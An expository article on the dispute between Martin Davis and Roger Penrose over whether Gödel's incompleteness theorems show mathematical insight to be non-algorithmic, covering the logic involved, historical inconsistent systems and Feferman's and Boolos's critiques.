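# Martin Davis and Roger Penrose on whether mathematical insight is algorithmic

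## What did Penrose think Gödel's theorem shows about the mind?

In his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can recognise truths in a way that no computer program could match, and that conscious thought must therefore involve something other than computation. His main evidence was a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Another logician, Martin Davis, disputed this use of the theorem in two short commentaries, "Is mathematical insight algorithmic?" (1990) and "How subtle is Gödel's theorem? More on Roger Penrose" (1993). His main objection was that nobody can see the truth Penrose relied on without first being convinced that certain axioms are free of contradiction. Penrose replied both times, in "The nonalgorithmic mind" (1990) and "An emperor still without mind" (1993).

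Davis (1928–2023) spent his career on computability, the branch of logic that studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. NYU Courant, the mathematics institute where he taught, describes his book *Computability and Unsolvability* (1958) as a seminal text. He is best known for his part in settling Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. The equation x² + y² = 2 has four such solutions, and x² + y² = 3 has none. Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved in 1961 that no such method exists for a wider class of equations, in which variables may also appear as exponents. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that none exists for Hilbert's original class either. Penrose came to the subject as an Oxford mathematician known for his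 work on general relativity and black holes.

Davis and Penrose's exchange took place in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints a main article with commentaries from several disciplines and a response by the author. In 1990 the journal published Penrose's summary of his book, followed by thirty-seven commentaries, including one by Davis. Penrose (1990) remarked in his response that the most negative commentaries came from researchers in artificial intelligence. Logicians and philosophers also objected to the conclusions he drew from Gödel's theorem.

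### Algorithms and formal systems

An algorithm is a step-by-step mechanical procedure for getting from given data to an answer. Alan Turing made the idea exact in the 1930s with an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It moves along an endless tape, reading one symbol at a time. A finite list of instructions determines whether it keeps or changes the symbol, which internal state it enters, and whether it then moves one step or halts. According to the Church-Turing thesis, there is a Turing machine for every computation on discrete quantities. Penrose therefore uses "algorithm" broadly, to cover rules of thumb, neural networks and learning programs, so long as a computer can run them. He also includes parallel computation, since parallel computers can compute nothing that a serial computer cannot.

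Turing also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will eventually halt. Penrose introduces his theme with a variant of this result, and the reasoning is good preparation for Gödel's. Suppose an algorithm A tests whether machines halt and never gives a wrong answer, though it may sometimes run forever without answering. If we number all the Turing machines, we can build a machine K that takes a number n and applies A to the question whether machine n halts on input n. K runs forever if A answers "yes" and halts if A answers "no".

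K has its own number, k, so one can run K on the input k. If A answered "yes", K would run forever, and if A answered "no", K would halt, so either answer would be wrong. Since A never gives wrong answers, it gives none here, and K never halts because it cannot proceed without one. Anyone who accepts that A is reliable therefore knows that this computation never halts, although A never gives an answer about it. Penrose comments that people can in this sense use insight to "outdo" any given algorithm of this kind.

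Gödel's theorem is about formal systems. A formal system F consists of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine can check whether any sequence of statements is a proof. The theorems of F are the statements that have proofs in F. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard elementary system for the natural numbers, has axioms for zero, for the step from each number to the next, and for addition and multiplication. It also has a principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. A much stronger system, Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), is enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

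A machine can generate exactly the theorems of the formal system F by running through all possible sequences of statements, checking whether each is a proof, and printing the last line of each one that is. Conversely, the output of any algorithm that generates mathematical statements can be taken as the axioms of a formal system. Penrose relies on this equivalence whenever he moves from what a formal system can prove to what an algorithmic mind could know.

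Two properties of formal systems, consistency and soundness, matter throughout the dispute. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, including "2 = 3". A system is sound if all its theorems are true when its symbols have their intended meanings. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may not be sound.

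### The two incompleteness theorems

According to the first incompleteness theorem, for every consistent formal system F in which one can do a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, there is an arithmetical statement that F neither proves nor refutes. (Gödel's original version needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936.) As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* emphasises, Gödel not only proved that such statements exist but also gave a method for mechanically producing a particular one from a specification of F. This statement is called the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F).

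Gödel first gave every formula and every proof in F a code number, so that facts about proofs become facts about numbers. F can then calculate, for any given x and y, whether the number x codes a proof of the formula with number y. Gödel next built a sentence G(F) that F can prove equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G(F).

Suppose F is consistent but proves G(F). Then some number codes the proof, and F can confirm this by calculation, so F also proves that G(F) has a proof. But that is equivalent to the negation of G(F), so F proves both G(F) and its negation, which contradicts the assumption that F is consistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G(F). Since G(F) is true exactly when no number codes a proof of it in F, G(F) is true if F is consistent.

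"Unprovable" here means unprovable in F. A mathematician can add G(F) to F as an axiom, and the resulting system proves G(F) trivially. That system then has a new Gödel sentence.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from this reasoning, which establishes "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F contains a little more arithmetic, it can prove that statement itself. If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which a consistent system cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. The theorem still allows consistency proofs by other means, such as the one Gerhard Gentzen gave for PA in 1936, using a form of induction that goes beyond what PA can prove.

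The second theorem makes it easy to construct a system that is consistent but not sound. One such system is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", expressed in arithmetical form. If this system were inconsistent, PA alone would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency. The second theorem rules this out, given that PA is consistent, so the enlarged system is also consistent. Yet its added axiom is false, so it is not sound. Soundness is therefore a stronger condition than consistency, while the truth of a system's Gödel sentence depends only on the system's consistency.

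### The argument of 1989

Penrose first concluded that Gödel had destroyed formalism as a philosophy of mathematics. Formalists had hoped to treat mathematics as a game played with symbols according to rules, without regard to what the symbols mean. Penrose argued that people see that G(F) is true by reflecting on the meaning of F's symbols, not by following F's rules. He concluded that no formal scheme can capture truth, meaning and mathematical insight.

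The step from mathematics to the mind comes in the last chapter of the book. Penrose assumes that mathematicians do follow an algorithm and tries to reduce the assumption to absurdity:

1. Suppose that human mathematicians form their conscious judgements of mathematical truth by means of an algorithm.
2. Different mathematicians might follow different algorithms. Mathematical arguments are communicable, however. An argument that convinces one mathematician, provided it contains no error, will convince any other who has fully grasped it. So the individual algorithms must be equivalent, and one formal system F represents how the whole community ascertains truth.
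3. Like any such system, F has a Gödel sentence G(F).
4. Whoever accepts the axioms and rules of F as valid ways of reaching truth must also accept that G(F) is true. If mathematicians knew that F was the system they use, they would therefore see that G(F) is true.
5. But F does not prove G(F), and F was supposed to cover everything that mathematicians can ascertain. This is a contradiction, so mathematicians cannot know that F is the system they use.
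6. The only remaining possibility is that their algorithm is too complicated or obscure for them ever to know that it is valid.
7. That is contrary to the whole character of mathematics. Mathematicians do not submit to rules that they could never hope to understand. They require that each step of an argument should reduce, at least in principle, to something simple and obvious. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

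Gödel's theorem supports the argument only as far as the fifth step, where a hidden algorithm is still possible. To rule that out, Penrose appealed to mathematical practice. He called the result "as blatant a reductio ad absurdum as we can hope to achieve", short of an actual mathematical proof. When he answered his commentators, he relied mainly on the fourth step, which moves from accepting F to accepting G(F).

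Arguments of this type were not new. Turing had considered one in the late 1940s in order to refute it, and Ernest Nagel and James Newman endorsed one in a popular book of 1958. The best-known version is by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who wrote in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove "that minds cannot be explained as machines". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* presents his reasoning as a reply to a mechanist, who proposes that the human mind is a machine with some definite specification. Lucas writes down the formal system that corresponds to the machine and constructs its Gödel sentence. The machine cannot produce this sentence as a truth of arithmetic, but Lucas can see that it is true, so his mind is not that machine. If the mechanist adds the sentence to the machine, the result is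 a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat the procedure. He needed to show only that each proposed machine falls short of the mind in one respect, and he did not claim that minds are better in every way.

Penrose thought that this argument does not reach a contradiction when applied to a single mathematician. If the formal system F describes how a particular mathematician arrives at truths, then G(F) is true and beyond that mathematician's reach. But the mathematician has no way to find out what F is, let alone become convinced that it is valid, so there is no reason to expect him or her to recognise G(F) as true. Lucas can wait for the mechanist to specify an algorithm, but Penrose wanted to exclude even an algorithm that nobody has specified, so he moved from the individual to the community. A private algorithm might well be an obscure fact about one person's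 brain, but Penrose found it much harder to believe that the public standard by which mathematicians explain proofs to one another and check them could be permanently unintelligible to all of them.

### From mathematics to physics

Penrose chose mathematics because it is the field in which one can state most precisely what it would mean for thought not to be algorithmic. He did not think that mathematicians have a special faculty which other people lack. If judgement goes beyond algorithms even in mathematics, where logic and correct calculation count for most, he saw every reason to expect the same of judgement elsewhere. He also thought that one must "see" that a proof is correct to be convinced by it, and he took this seeing to be the essence of consciousness. In his view, consciousness evolved because it allows animals to form non-algorithmic judgements about how to behave.

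Penrose believed that brains obey the same physical laws as everything else, so if conscious thought is not computable, some of the physics it depends on cannot be computable either. He held that a law can be mathematically precise without being computable. He looked for such a law at the border between quantum physics, which describes atoms and molecules, and the classical physics of everyday objects. He proposed that gravity causes a combination of quantum possibilities to collapse into a single outcome at this border, and that the brain might use this process as the connections between its neurons grow and shrink. He offered the suggestion about neurons tentatively and said that his case did not depend on it.

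These conclusions set Penrose apart from two established positions. Supporters of what he called strong AI held that mental activity consists of carrying out a suitable algorithm. The philosopher John Searle denied that computation could by itself produce understanding, but he accepted that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does. Penrose thought that computation alone could not properly simulate even the outward effects of conscious thought, such as what a mathematician says and writes. He allowed that an artificial device could be genuinely intelligent, but only if it used the same non-computable physics as the brain, and he preferred not to call such a device a machine.

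## Where did Davis say the argument goes wrong?

In his 1990 commentary, Davis argued that Penrose looked for insight in the wrong place. An algorithm can produce the Gödel sentence of any formal system, so people need insight only to convince themselves that the system is consistent, and Davis thought human insight has a poor record of judging consistency. To make the point, he went through Gödel's theorem in more detail than Penrose had, beginning with an earlier theorem of Gödel's.

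### Why mathematicians agree about proofs

Penrose had relied on the fact that mathematicians readily convince one another of correct proofs. Davis explained this agreement with first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "implies", "all" and "there exists". Mathematicians can in principle do all their reasoning in this logic.

Logicians have two definitions of what it means for a statement to follow from a set of premises. Under the semantic definition, a statement follows if it is true under every interpretation of the non-logical symbols that makes all the premises true. Davis put this metaphorically, saying that the statement is true in every Platonic world in which the premises are true. Under the syntactic definition, a statement follows if one can derive it from the premises in finitely many steps, using fixed rules for manipulating symbols. One such rule lets one infer "B"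 from "A" and "A implies B". Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved in his 1929 doctoral dissertation, shows that the two definitions are equivalent.

Whenever a statement follows from some axioms, there is a derivation that a machine can check line by line. Mathematicians who accept the same axioms therefore have a mechanical standard for judging proofs, so Davis saw no mystery in their agreement. Finding a proof is harder, because Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it follows from given premises. But Penrose's evidence concerned arguments that somebody had already found and explained.

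Davis's explanation leaves open why anyone should accept the axioms. The logician George Boolos pressed this point in another commentary in the same issue, *On "Seeing" the Truth of the Gödel Sentence* (1990). When mathematicians quickly accept a new proof, he wrote, they may see only that the result follows from the rest of accepted mathematics. Penrose had given no argument that they see the result to be true outright.

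Despite their names, the completeness and incompleteness theorems do not conflict. If F is consistent and does not prove G(F), then the completeness theorem implies that some interpretation makes the axioms of F true and G(F) false. That interpretation contains "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. G(F) is still true of the ordinary numbers, but it does not follow from the axioms.

### Gödel's theorem as a statement about equations

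Davis then stated the incompleteness theorem in an unusually concrete form. There is an algorithm that takes any consistent set of axioms and outputs a polynomial equation P = 0. The equation has no integer solutions, but nobody can deduce this from the axioms.

This version depends on the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem. In his 1950 dissertation, Davis studied listable sets, whose members a computer program can print one after another. He conjectured that every listable set can be described by a polynomial equation with a parameter a, which has a solution exactly when a belongs to the set (De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues, *Martin Davis*, 2025). For example, the equation a − x² = 0 describes the perfect squares. Davis came close to proving the conjecture, but his description needed one extra condition of the form "for every y up to z". His later work with Putnam and Robinson,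 which Matiyasevich completed, removed that condition.

One can now build an equation for a formal system F in three steps:

1. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in F and halts if it finds a proof of "0 = 1".
2. Number all programs, and consider the set of those that halt. This set is listable, since a computer can run all the programs in rotation, a few steps at a time, and print the number of each one that stops. It therefore has a polynomial equation with a parameter a.
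3. Replace a by the number of the program from step 1. The resulting equation has a solution exactly when that program halts, which is exactly when F is inconsistent.

So if F is consistent, the equation has no solutions. A system that includes PA can prove the link between this equation and its own consistency. If it could also prove that the equation has no solutions, it would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) describes such an equation for ZFC, though working out the numbers in it would be tedious.

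The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the polynomial version under a condition slightly stronger than consistency, and says that avoiding this condition is "tricky". For systems that include PA, the construction above requires only consistency, as Davis's statement does.

Putting the theorem this way also makes it easier to say what it means for a Gödel sentence to be true. In *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, Krajewski (2020) suggests that people who find the notion of mathematical truth obscure may accept it more easily for the statement that a particular equation has no integer solution.

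### Where insight would have to come in

Davis pointed out that an algorithm supplies the equation. He wrote that "if insight is involved," it must be in becoming convinced that the axioms are consistent. Without that conviction, nobody has a reason to believe the equation has no solutions.

An example, which is not Davis's own, shows why it matters whether the axioms are consistent. Given the axioms of PA, the algorithm writes a program that searches for a contradiction, converts the program into an equation and prints the equation. PA is consistent, so the equation has no solutions. Given the system in the German logician Gottlob Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, the algorithm goes through the same steps and prints another equation. But Frege's system is inconsistent, so the search eventually finds a proof of "0 = 1", the program halts, and this equation has a solution. A mathematician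 who trusted Frege's system in 1901 could have reasoned as Penrose recommends and wrongly concluded that this equation has no solutions.

The algorithm treats PA and Frege's system alike. No better algorithm could separate the consistent systems from the inconsistent ones in every case, because an algorithm that did so would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program runs forever, one could add the axiom "this program never halts" to elementary arithmetic and test the enlarged system for consistency. If the program halts, this can be proved in arithmetic by calculation, which contradicts the new axiom. If it never halts, the new axiom is true and causes no contradiction.

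Penrose might accept all this and say that people succeed where the algorithm fails, by grasping what the axioms mean. Davis answered that very good logicians have tried to do this and failed.

### Five logicians and their systems

Davis named Frege, Haskell Curry, Church, W. V. Quine and Rosser as great logicians who had seriously proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent. "'Insight' didn't help," he commented. He later said that the list of such logicians "reads like an honor roll" (quoted in Hazen 2003, *Davis's honor Roll*).

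In Frege's system, every property determined a collection of the things that have it. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. This collection is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Frege discussed the contradiction in an appendix to his second volume, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic* dates to October 1902.

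Church and Curry both tried to base logic on functions instead of sets. Seldin (2008), in *The Logic of Curry and Church*, relates that Church found a contradiction in his 1932 axioms soon after writing them down, and published a repaired version in 1933. Church's students Stephen Kleene and Rosser then proved the repaired system inconsistent, and their proof also applied to Curry's system. After learning of the inconsistency, Curry at first wrongly blamed his axioms for "all". In 1942 he found a much simpler contradiction, which showed that his axioms for "if ... then" were enough to cause the inconsistency.

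To derive Curry's contradiction in a system of this kind, one takes any statement A and constructs a statement X that is equivalent to "if X, then A". If X holds, then so does "if X, then A", and A follows. This proves "if X, then A" without any assumption. That statement is equivalent to X, so X holds, and therefore A holds. Since A can be any statement, the system proves everything, including "0 = 1". Rosser (1984), in *Highlights of the History of the Lambda-Calculus*, calls the episode a debacle and adds that the "natural" axioms for a later theory of Curry's also led to a contradiction.

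The system in Quine's *Mathematical Logic* (1940) was inconsistent because an older paradox, named after Cesare Burali-Forti, could be derived in it. The paradox concerns the ordinal numbers, which continue the sequence "first, second, third" beyond the finite. If all the ordinals form a set, that set has an ordinal of its own, which must be larger than every ordinal, including itself. Rosser and Roger Lyndon, a former student of Quine's, each discovered the inconsistency.

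Rosser is on the list because of his textbook *Logic for Mathematicians*. Davis (2006) explains in *inconsistency* that Rosser built it on New Foundations, another of Quine's systems, and devoted a chapter to consequences of the axiom of choice. According to this axiom, there is a way to choose one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, however large. Ernst Specker proved in the 1950s that the axiom can be disproved in New Foundations, and Holmes (2015) sets out this result in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent*. Rosser was angry with Davis for including him on the list.

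Rosser had some reason to complain, because the fault lay in combining New Foundations with the axiom of choice. Holmes and Wilshaw have proved that New Foundations alone is consistent, and *What David Teaches Goliath* (2026) reports that the proof-checking program Lean has verified their central construction. Still, the system's consistency had been an open question since Quine proposed it in 1937, and decades of reflection on the axioms did not answer it.

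Davis once tried to make a computer derive "0 = 1" from New Foundations with the axiom of choice. The combination is inconsistent, so a derivation exists, but the computer never found one. Davis noted that the shortest proof of a contradiction can be very long. People who work in an inconsistent system may therefore not run into a contradiction for a long time.

The five failures show that excellent logicians can be wrong about consistency. They are weaker evidence about familiar mathematics, because most of these systems were new and extremely general. Hazen argued that the list "ought to be an honor roll", because anyone who never risks inconsistency is not being general or foundational enough.

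### From arithmetic to set theory

Davis did not claim that all axioms are equally doubtful. He was confident that the equation for PA has no solutions, because mathematicians can prove PA consistent by methods he considered unproblematic, although those methods, like Gentzen's, must go beyond PA. But Chow, in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, describes a 2010 lecture in which the Fields Medalist Vladimir Voevodsky said that he found the standard proofs unconvincing and seriously suspected that PA might be inconsistent. The following year, the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that PA is inconsistent, but he withdrew it after others found an error.

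Davis thought most mathematicians would accept that the corresponding equation for ZFC has no solutions, "but hardly on the basis of a sudden insight". Their confidence had grown slowly over almost a century. He expected most experts to be very cautious about even stronger systems. These add axioms asserting that extremely large infinite sets exist, or the axiom of projective determinacy, under which one player has a winning strategy in each of a wide class of infinite games. Adding axioms can never make a system safer, because any contradiction in the original system remains in the larger one.

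Davis compared new axioms to new physical theories, which scientists accept on similar grounds. On this view, Penrose's step from accepting F to accepting G(F) is only as secure as the acceptance of F, which for strong systems rests largely on experience. His own experiment with the computer suggests that such experience is limited evidence, because a contradiction could lie far beyond any proof yet written.

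Boolos was more sceptical about set theory. He was willing to grant that people can see that PA is consistent, and hence that its Gödel sentence is true. But PA covers only a fragment of mathematical reasoning, whereas Penrose's argument concerns all of it. Boolos held that for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, people can see only that if ZF is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is unprovable in ZF and therefore true. He thought they cannot conclude that the sentence is true, because they cannot see that ZF is consistent. He wrote that none of ZF's axioms forces itself on us the way "x + 0 = x" does.

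Boolos told a true story about two distinguished set theorists, whom he called J and M. J sent M an apparent proof that a system M was fond of, ZF with an added axiom about a very large infinite set, is inconsistent. M found the error on about page 39. He may have been reasonably confident beforehand that the proof contained an error, but in Boolos's view he did not know it. Boolos asked whether mathematicians today are better placed with regard to ZF than Frege was in May 1902, a month before Russell's letter. Somebody might discover a million-page derivation of "0 = 1" two hundred years from now.

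Boolos sets a high standard for knowledge. One could argue that a century of successful use is enough to know that ZF is consistent, just as people know many things about the physical world that they cannot prove. Davis's objection would still hold, because mathematicians would not have learned this by following Gödel's proof, which assumes consistency.

### What Davis left open

Davis left open whether mathematical insight is algorithmic. He allowed "room for disagreement" about whether people develop and accept theories, in mathematics or physics, by algorithmic processes. An algorithm might or might not be able to weigh the considerations that led mathematicians to trust ZFC. He concluded that Gödel's theorem does not settle the question, because it applies to a system only once somebody has specified the axioms, and it does not explain how people come to believe them.

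## Is the step from a system to its Gödel sentence beyond any algorithm?

Davis and Boolos had argued that nobody can see that G(F) is true without first knowing that F is consistent. Penrose did not dispute this in his 1990 reply, but said his critics had attacked a claim he did not make. He claimed only that anyone who already accepts F as sound must also accept G(F) as true, not that people can always see the truth of G(F) in a particular case. He assumed that people had accepted F, and treated how they came to accept it as a separate matter.

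Penrose thought that in all mathematical reasoning, mathematicians see that a new truth follows from what they already accept, rather than perceiving it in isolation. In his view the step from F to G(F), which he called the Gödelian insight, is as good a way of getting new truths from old as any other. But the rules of F don't include this step, because a sound F does not prove G(F). F therefore leaves out something that mathematicians know how to do. The same is true of every other formal system, so Penrose concluded that mathematicians' insights cannot be formalised.

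### Why trust F more than G(F)?

Penrose replied to Davis that he could not understand how anyone could find arguments within F more acceptable than the argument from F to G(F). A mathematician who proves a theorem in ZFC relies on ZFC, and if ZFC is inconsistent, the proof is worthless. Penrose also pointed out that G(F) is always either true or a theorem of F. If F is consistent, G(F) is true, and if F is inconsistent, F proves G(F) along with everything else. So someone who believes everything F proves never gains a new false belief by also believing G(F).

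Davis had raised doubts about systems that describe enormous infinite sets. To avoid these doubts, Penrose considered only statements of the form "Q(n) is true for every natural number n", where an algorithm can check Q(n) for any given n. One such statement is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The Gödel sentence G(F) is another, since it is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G(F) in F.

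For universal statements, the challenge is stronger than Penrose realised. Relying on F's theorems of this kind takes exactly as much trust as accepting G(F), whereas he thought it took more. This follows from an observation of Hilbert's that the logician Solomon Feferman sets out in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument* (1995). Suppose F is consistent and proves that Q(n) holds for every n. If Q failed for some number, say 1,000, F could prove by calculation that Q(1,000) is false, which would contradict its own theorem. So every universal statement that a consistent system proves is true. An inconsistent system proves false ones too. Trusting all of F's universal theorems therefore amounts to believing that F is consistent, which is all one needs to accept G(F).

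A mathematician can still trust a particular proof without trusting the whole of F, because each proof uses only finitely many axioms, whereas G(F) depends on all of them together. PA and ZFC can each prove the consistency of any finite selection of their own axioms, so a cautious mathematician can vouch for the axioms behind each proof without going beyond the system. This defence is rather strained for PA, since people normally accept induction as a general principle and not one instance at a time. It is more natural for ZFC, because much of the confidence in ZFC comes from experience.

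Davis could also have accepted the challenge. Penrose counted him among mathematicians "of a formalist disposition", but De Mol and colleagues describe his outlook as empirical. In "Pragmatic Platonism" (2012), Davis wrote that he would be very sceptical of a supposed proof that PA is inconsistent, but would not say he knew it must be wrong. Someone with this attitude can believe the theorems of PA and its Gödel sentence with much the same confidence, and can grant Penrose's conditional claim. The remaining question is whether the conditional describes anything that a machine cannot do.

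### What a machine can already prove

The second incompleteness theorem and its proof showed that a consistent F that includes PA can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)", but not that F is consistent. Feferman explains that PA alone proves this conditional and its converse. A program that prints the theorems of PA will therefore eventually print the conditional for any such F. So the step from F to G(F) goes beyond F only because the person taking it believes that F is consistent, and Davis had located any insight in that belief.

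Penrose could object that his own conditional refers to the soundness of F, meaning that all its theorems are true. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent system of this kind can define truth for all the statements of its own language, so F cannot express this claim. But G(F) follows from the consistency of F, a weaker claim that F can express. A machine can also reason about the soundness of F if its programmers give it a richer system, with a symbol that means "true in the language of F".

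The computer scientist John McCarthy recalls in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* that he illustrated the point in a review of Penrose's book with an imaginary conversation between Penrose and a computer program. The program offers to prove Gödel's theorem for any suitable system. It will also use any formalisation of arithmetic that Penrose likes, provided that Penrose vouches for its consistency.

### Does the argument need omega-consistency?

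Penrose told his critics that his argument, as he had presented it, depended on omega-consistency, a stronger property than consistency. A system is omega-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number lacks it. Such a system can still be consistent, because no two of these theorems need contradict each other. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that some number codes a proof of "0 = 1" in PA, but for any given number it also proves, by a direct check, that the number does not code such a proof.

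Penrose added that a much weaker assumption is enough, but he attached philosophical importance to the stronger property, omega-consistency, because it depends on "for all" meaning "for all natural numbers". He took this as a sign that the Gödelian insight comes from understanding what the symbols of F mean, and he concluded that meaning cannot be formalised.

Feferman's review of Penrose's next book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), shows that the stronger property is unnecessary, since consistency is enough to make G(F) true. Omega-consistency, or a weaker form of it, is needed only for also showing that F does not prove the negation of G(F), which Penrose's argument does not use. Feferman therefore calls omega-consistency a red herring here. Penrose later acknowledged that he had misunderstood how it relates to Gödel's first theorem.

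The correction does not refute the conditional, but it weakens the inference about meaning. A system is consistent as long as no derivation in it ends in "0 = 1", which is a fact about strings of symbols. Penrose could still say that people believe PA is consistent because they understand its axioms as statements about numbers. Feferman replies that people can become convinced in other ways. Logicians can sometimes reduce the consistency of one system to that of another which they have better reason to accept, without assuming that the first system describes anything. He writes that they have used such reductions to secure much of ordinary mathematics on the basis of relatively weak systems.

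### Building the step into a system

Davis and three other commentators had objected that a machine could carry out the step from a formal system F to its Gödel sentence G(F). Penrose replied by constructing a system he called F*, which adds one rule to F. The rule allows one to infer, from any finite set of theorems, the Gödel sentence of the system that has those theorems as axioms and uses the rules of F. F* proves G(F), then the Gödel sentence of F with G(F) added, and so on for as many steps as one likes. If F is sound, so is F*. But F* is itself a formal system, so it has a Gödel sentence, G(F*), which it does not prove. Anyone who accepts F as sound can therefore see that G(F*) is true. A programmer could automate this step too, but the result would be another system with its own Gödel sentence.

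Penrose called the Gödelian insight a "slippery character" that escapes whenever someone seems to have captured it in an algorithm. He agreed that once people turn an insight into exact rules, a robot can follow them faster and more accurately than a person. But he thought the robot lacks the insight that led people to choose those rules.

Penrose gave the same reply to Davis's algorithm for turning axioms into a polynomial equation. He said people need insight to know that the equation's insolubility expresses the consistency of the axioms. Davis himself had supplied some of that insight, and many similar-looking procedures would be wrong. Mathematicians did need insight to discover the construction. But once they had found it, its correctness became an ordinary theorem that a machine working in PA can check, although someone still has to trust PA.

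F* does show that no single formal system contains every valid application of the step. But accepting G(F*) requires trusting F*, just as accepting G(F) requires trusting F. Trust in F extends to F* only if it is trust that F is sound. Feferman gives an example in which consistency is not enough. If F is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", then F is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. But that sentence is equivalent to "F is consistent", which implies that PA is consistent and contradicts the added axiom, so adding this true sentence to F makes the system inconsistent. Repeating the step safely therefore requires knowing more about F than the first application did.

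Another commentator, Robert Kentridge, complained that Penrose had shown only that people can do better than one particular algorithm, not all of them. Penrose compared his argument with Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. For any prime n proposed as the largest, all the prime factors of n! + 1 exceed n, so a larger prime exists. Similarly, he said, if every given algorithm fails to match human mathematicians, then no algorithm matches them.

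The comparison answers Kentridge on the logic, but it hides a difference between the two constructions. Euclid's works for every number, even one that nobody knows anything about. Gödel's yields a truth only if the system is consistent, and people can recognise that truth by Penrose's method only if they know the system is consistent. Penrose's wording reflects this restriction, since he concluded that people do not find mathematical truths by any "knowable" algorithm.

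### Continuing through the transfinite

Turing had studied in 1939 what happens when one keeps repeating the step. Stage 0 is PA. Stage 1 adds the statement that PA is consistent, which is equivalent to adding PA's Gödel sentence. Stage 2 adds the statement that stage 1 is consistent, and so on. Stage ω comes after all the finite stages and combines everything they prove. If F is PA, stage ω is in effect Penrose's F*. Adding the statement that stage ω is consistent gives stage ω + 1, and the process continues.

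The stages are numbered by ordinals. For each stage to be a formal system, a machine must be able to list its axioms, and to do that the machine needs a program that describes the order of the earlier stages. For example, a program can describe one infinite sequence followed by another by putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones. The order must also be a well-ordering, which means that it has no infinite descending sequence. Otherwise a supposed stage might rest on an earlier one, that one on a still earlier one, and so on without end.

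No algorithm can recognise all the programs that describe well-orderings. Given any program M, we can arrange the natural numbers in their usual order for as long as M runs and, if M halts at step s, put all the numbers from s onwards in reverse. A computer can always work out which of two numbers comes first in this arrangement. The arrangement is a well-ordering exactly when M never halts, so an algorithm that recognised well-orderings would solve the halting problem.

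Turing proved that every true universal statement has a proof at some stage, and Feferman remarks that the stage is surprisingly low. Turing's proof relies on a trick, so it does not show that patiently repeating the Gödelian insight leads to all such truths. To prove that every number has the property Q, we write a program that lists stages 0, 1, 2 and so on while testing Q(0), Q(1), Q(2) and so on. If the program finds a counterexample, it instead lists the stage that comes after the system it is defining.

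Let S be the system that this program defines. If there were a counterexample to Q, S would contain the statement that S is consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem S would then be inconsistent. PA can prove this, so the next stage, which adds "S is consistent" to S, proves that there is no counterexample. If Q holds for every number, S is just stage ω under an unusual description, and the next stage's proof is correct. But we can know that S is a genuine stage only if we already know that the program never finds a counterexample, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

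In 1962 Feferman showed that adding consistency statements is not enough to prove all true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", even if one continues through all the ordinals that programs can describe. The same is true if each stage instead adds, for every statement A, the principle "if the previous stage proves A, then A". With a stronger principle, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof at some stage. This principle says, for each property P, that every number the previous stage proves to have P does have P. But no algorithm can tell in general which descriptions of stages are genuine.

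Pereira notes in *Gödel and Computability* that Turing compared recognising them to intuition, and that he found his results disappointing because one could not count how many intuitive steps a theorem needed. Penrose was therefore right that no algorithm fixed in advance can carry the process through all these stages, and Feferman agrees.

Mathematicians have recognised many descriptions as genuine, but nobody has shown that they could recognise every one. If they could, they could use Turing's trick to learn every true universal statement of arithmetic. Penrose explicitly denied that his argument assumed such powers, though he thought it possible that mathematicians face no limits in principle. The transfinite results show that every algorithm fails to recognise some genuine stages, but they don't rule out that people do too. Penrose needed a reason to think that human insight goes further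 than every algorithm, and the Gödelian step does not provide one.

### The exchange of 1993

Davis returned to the argument in "How subtle is Gödel's theorem?", a two-page commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1993). Penrose (1993) replied to Davis and four other commentators in *An emperor still without mind*. One of the four also wrote about the Gödelian argument, while the rest wrote mostly about quantum physics. Later scholars mention Davis's commentary only briefly. De Mol and colleagues say that Davis rejected Penrose's claims in both commentaries "with clear technical arguments", and describe him as a writer who could not stand claims he thought false or badly argued. Panu Raatikainen cites both commentaries, along with works by other logicians and philosophers, against Lucas's and Penrose's conclusions.

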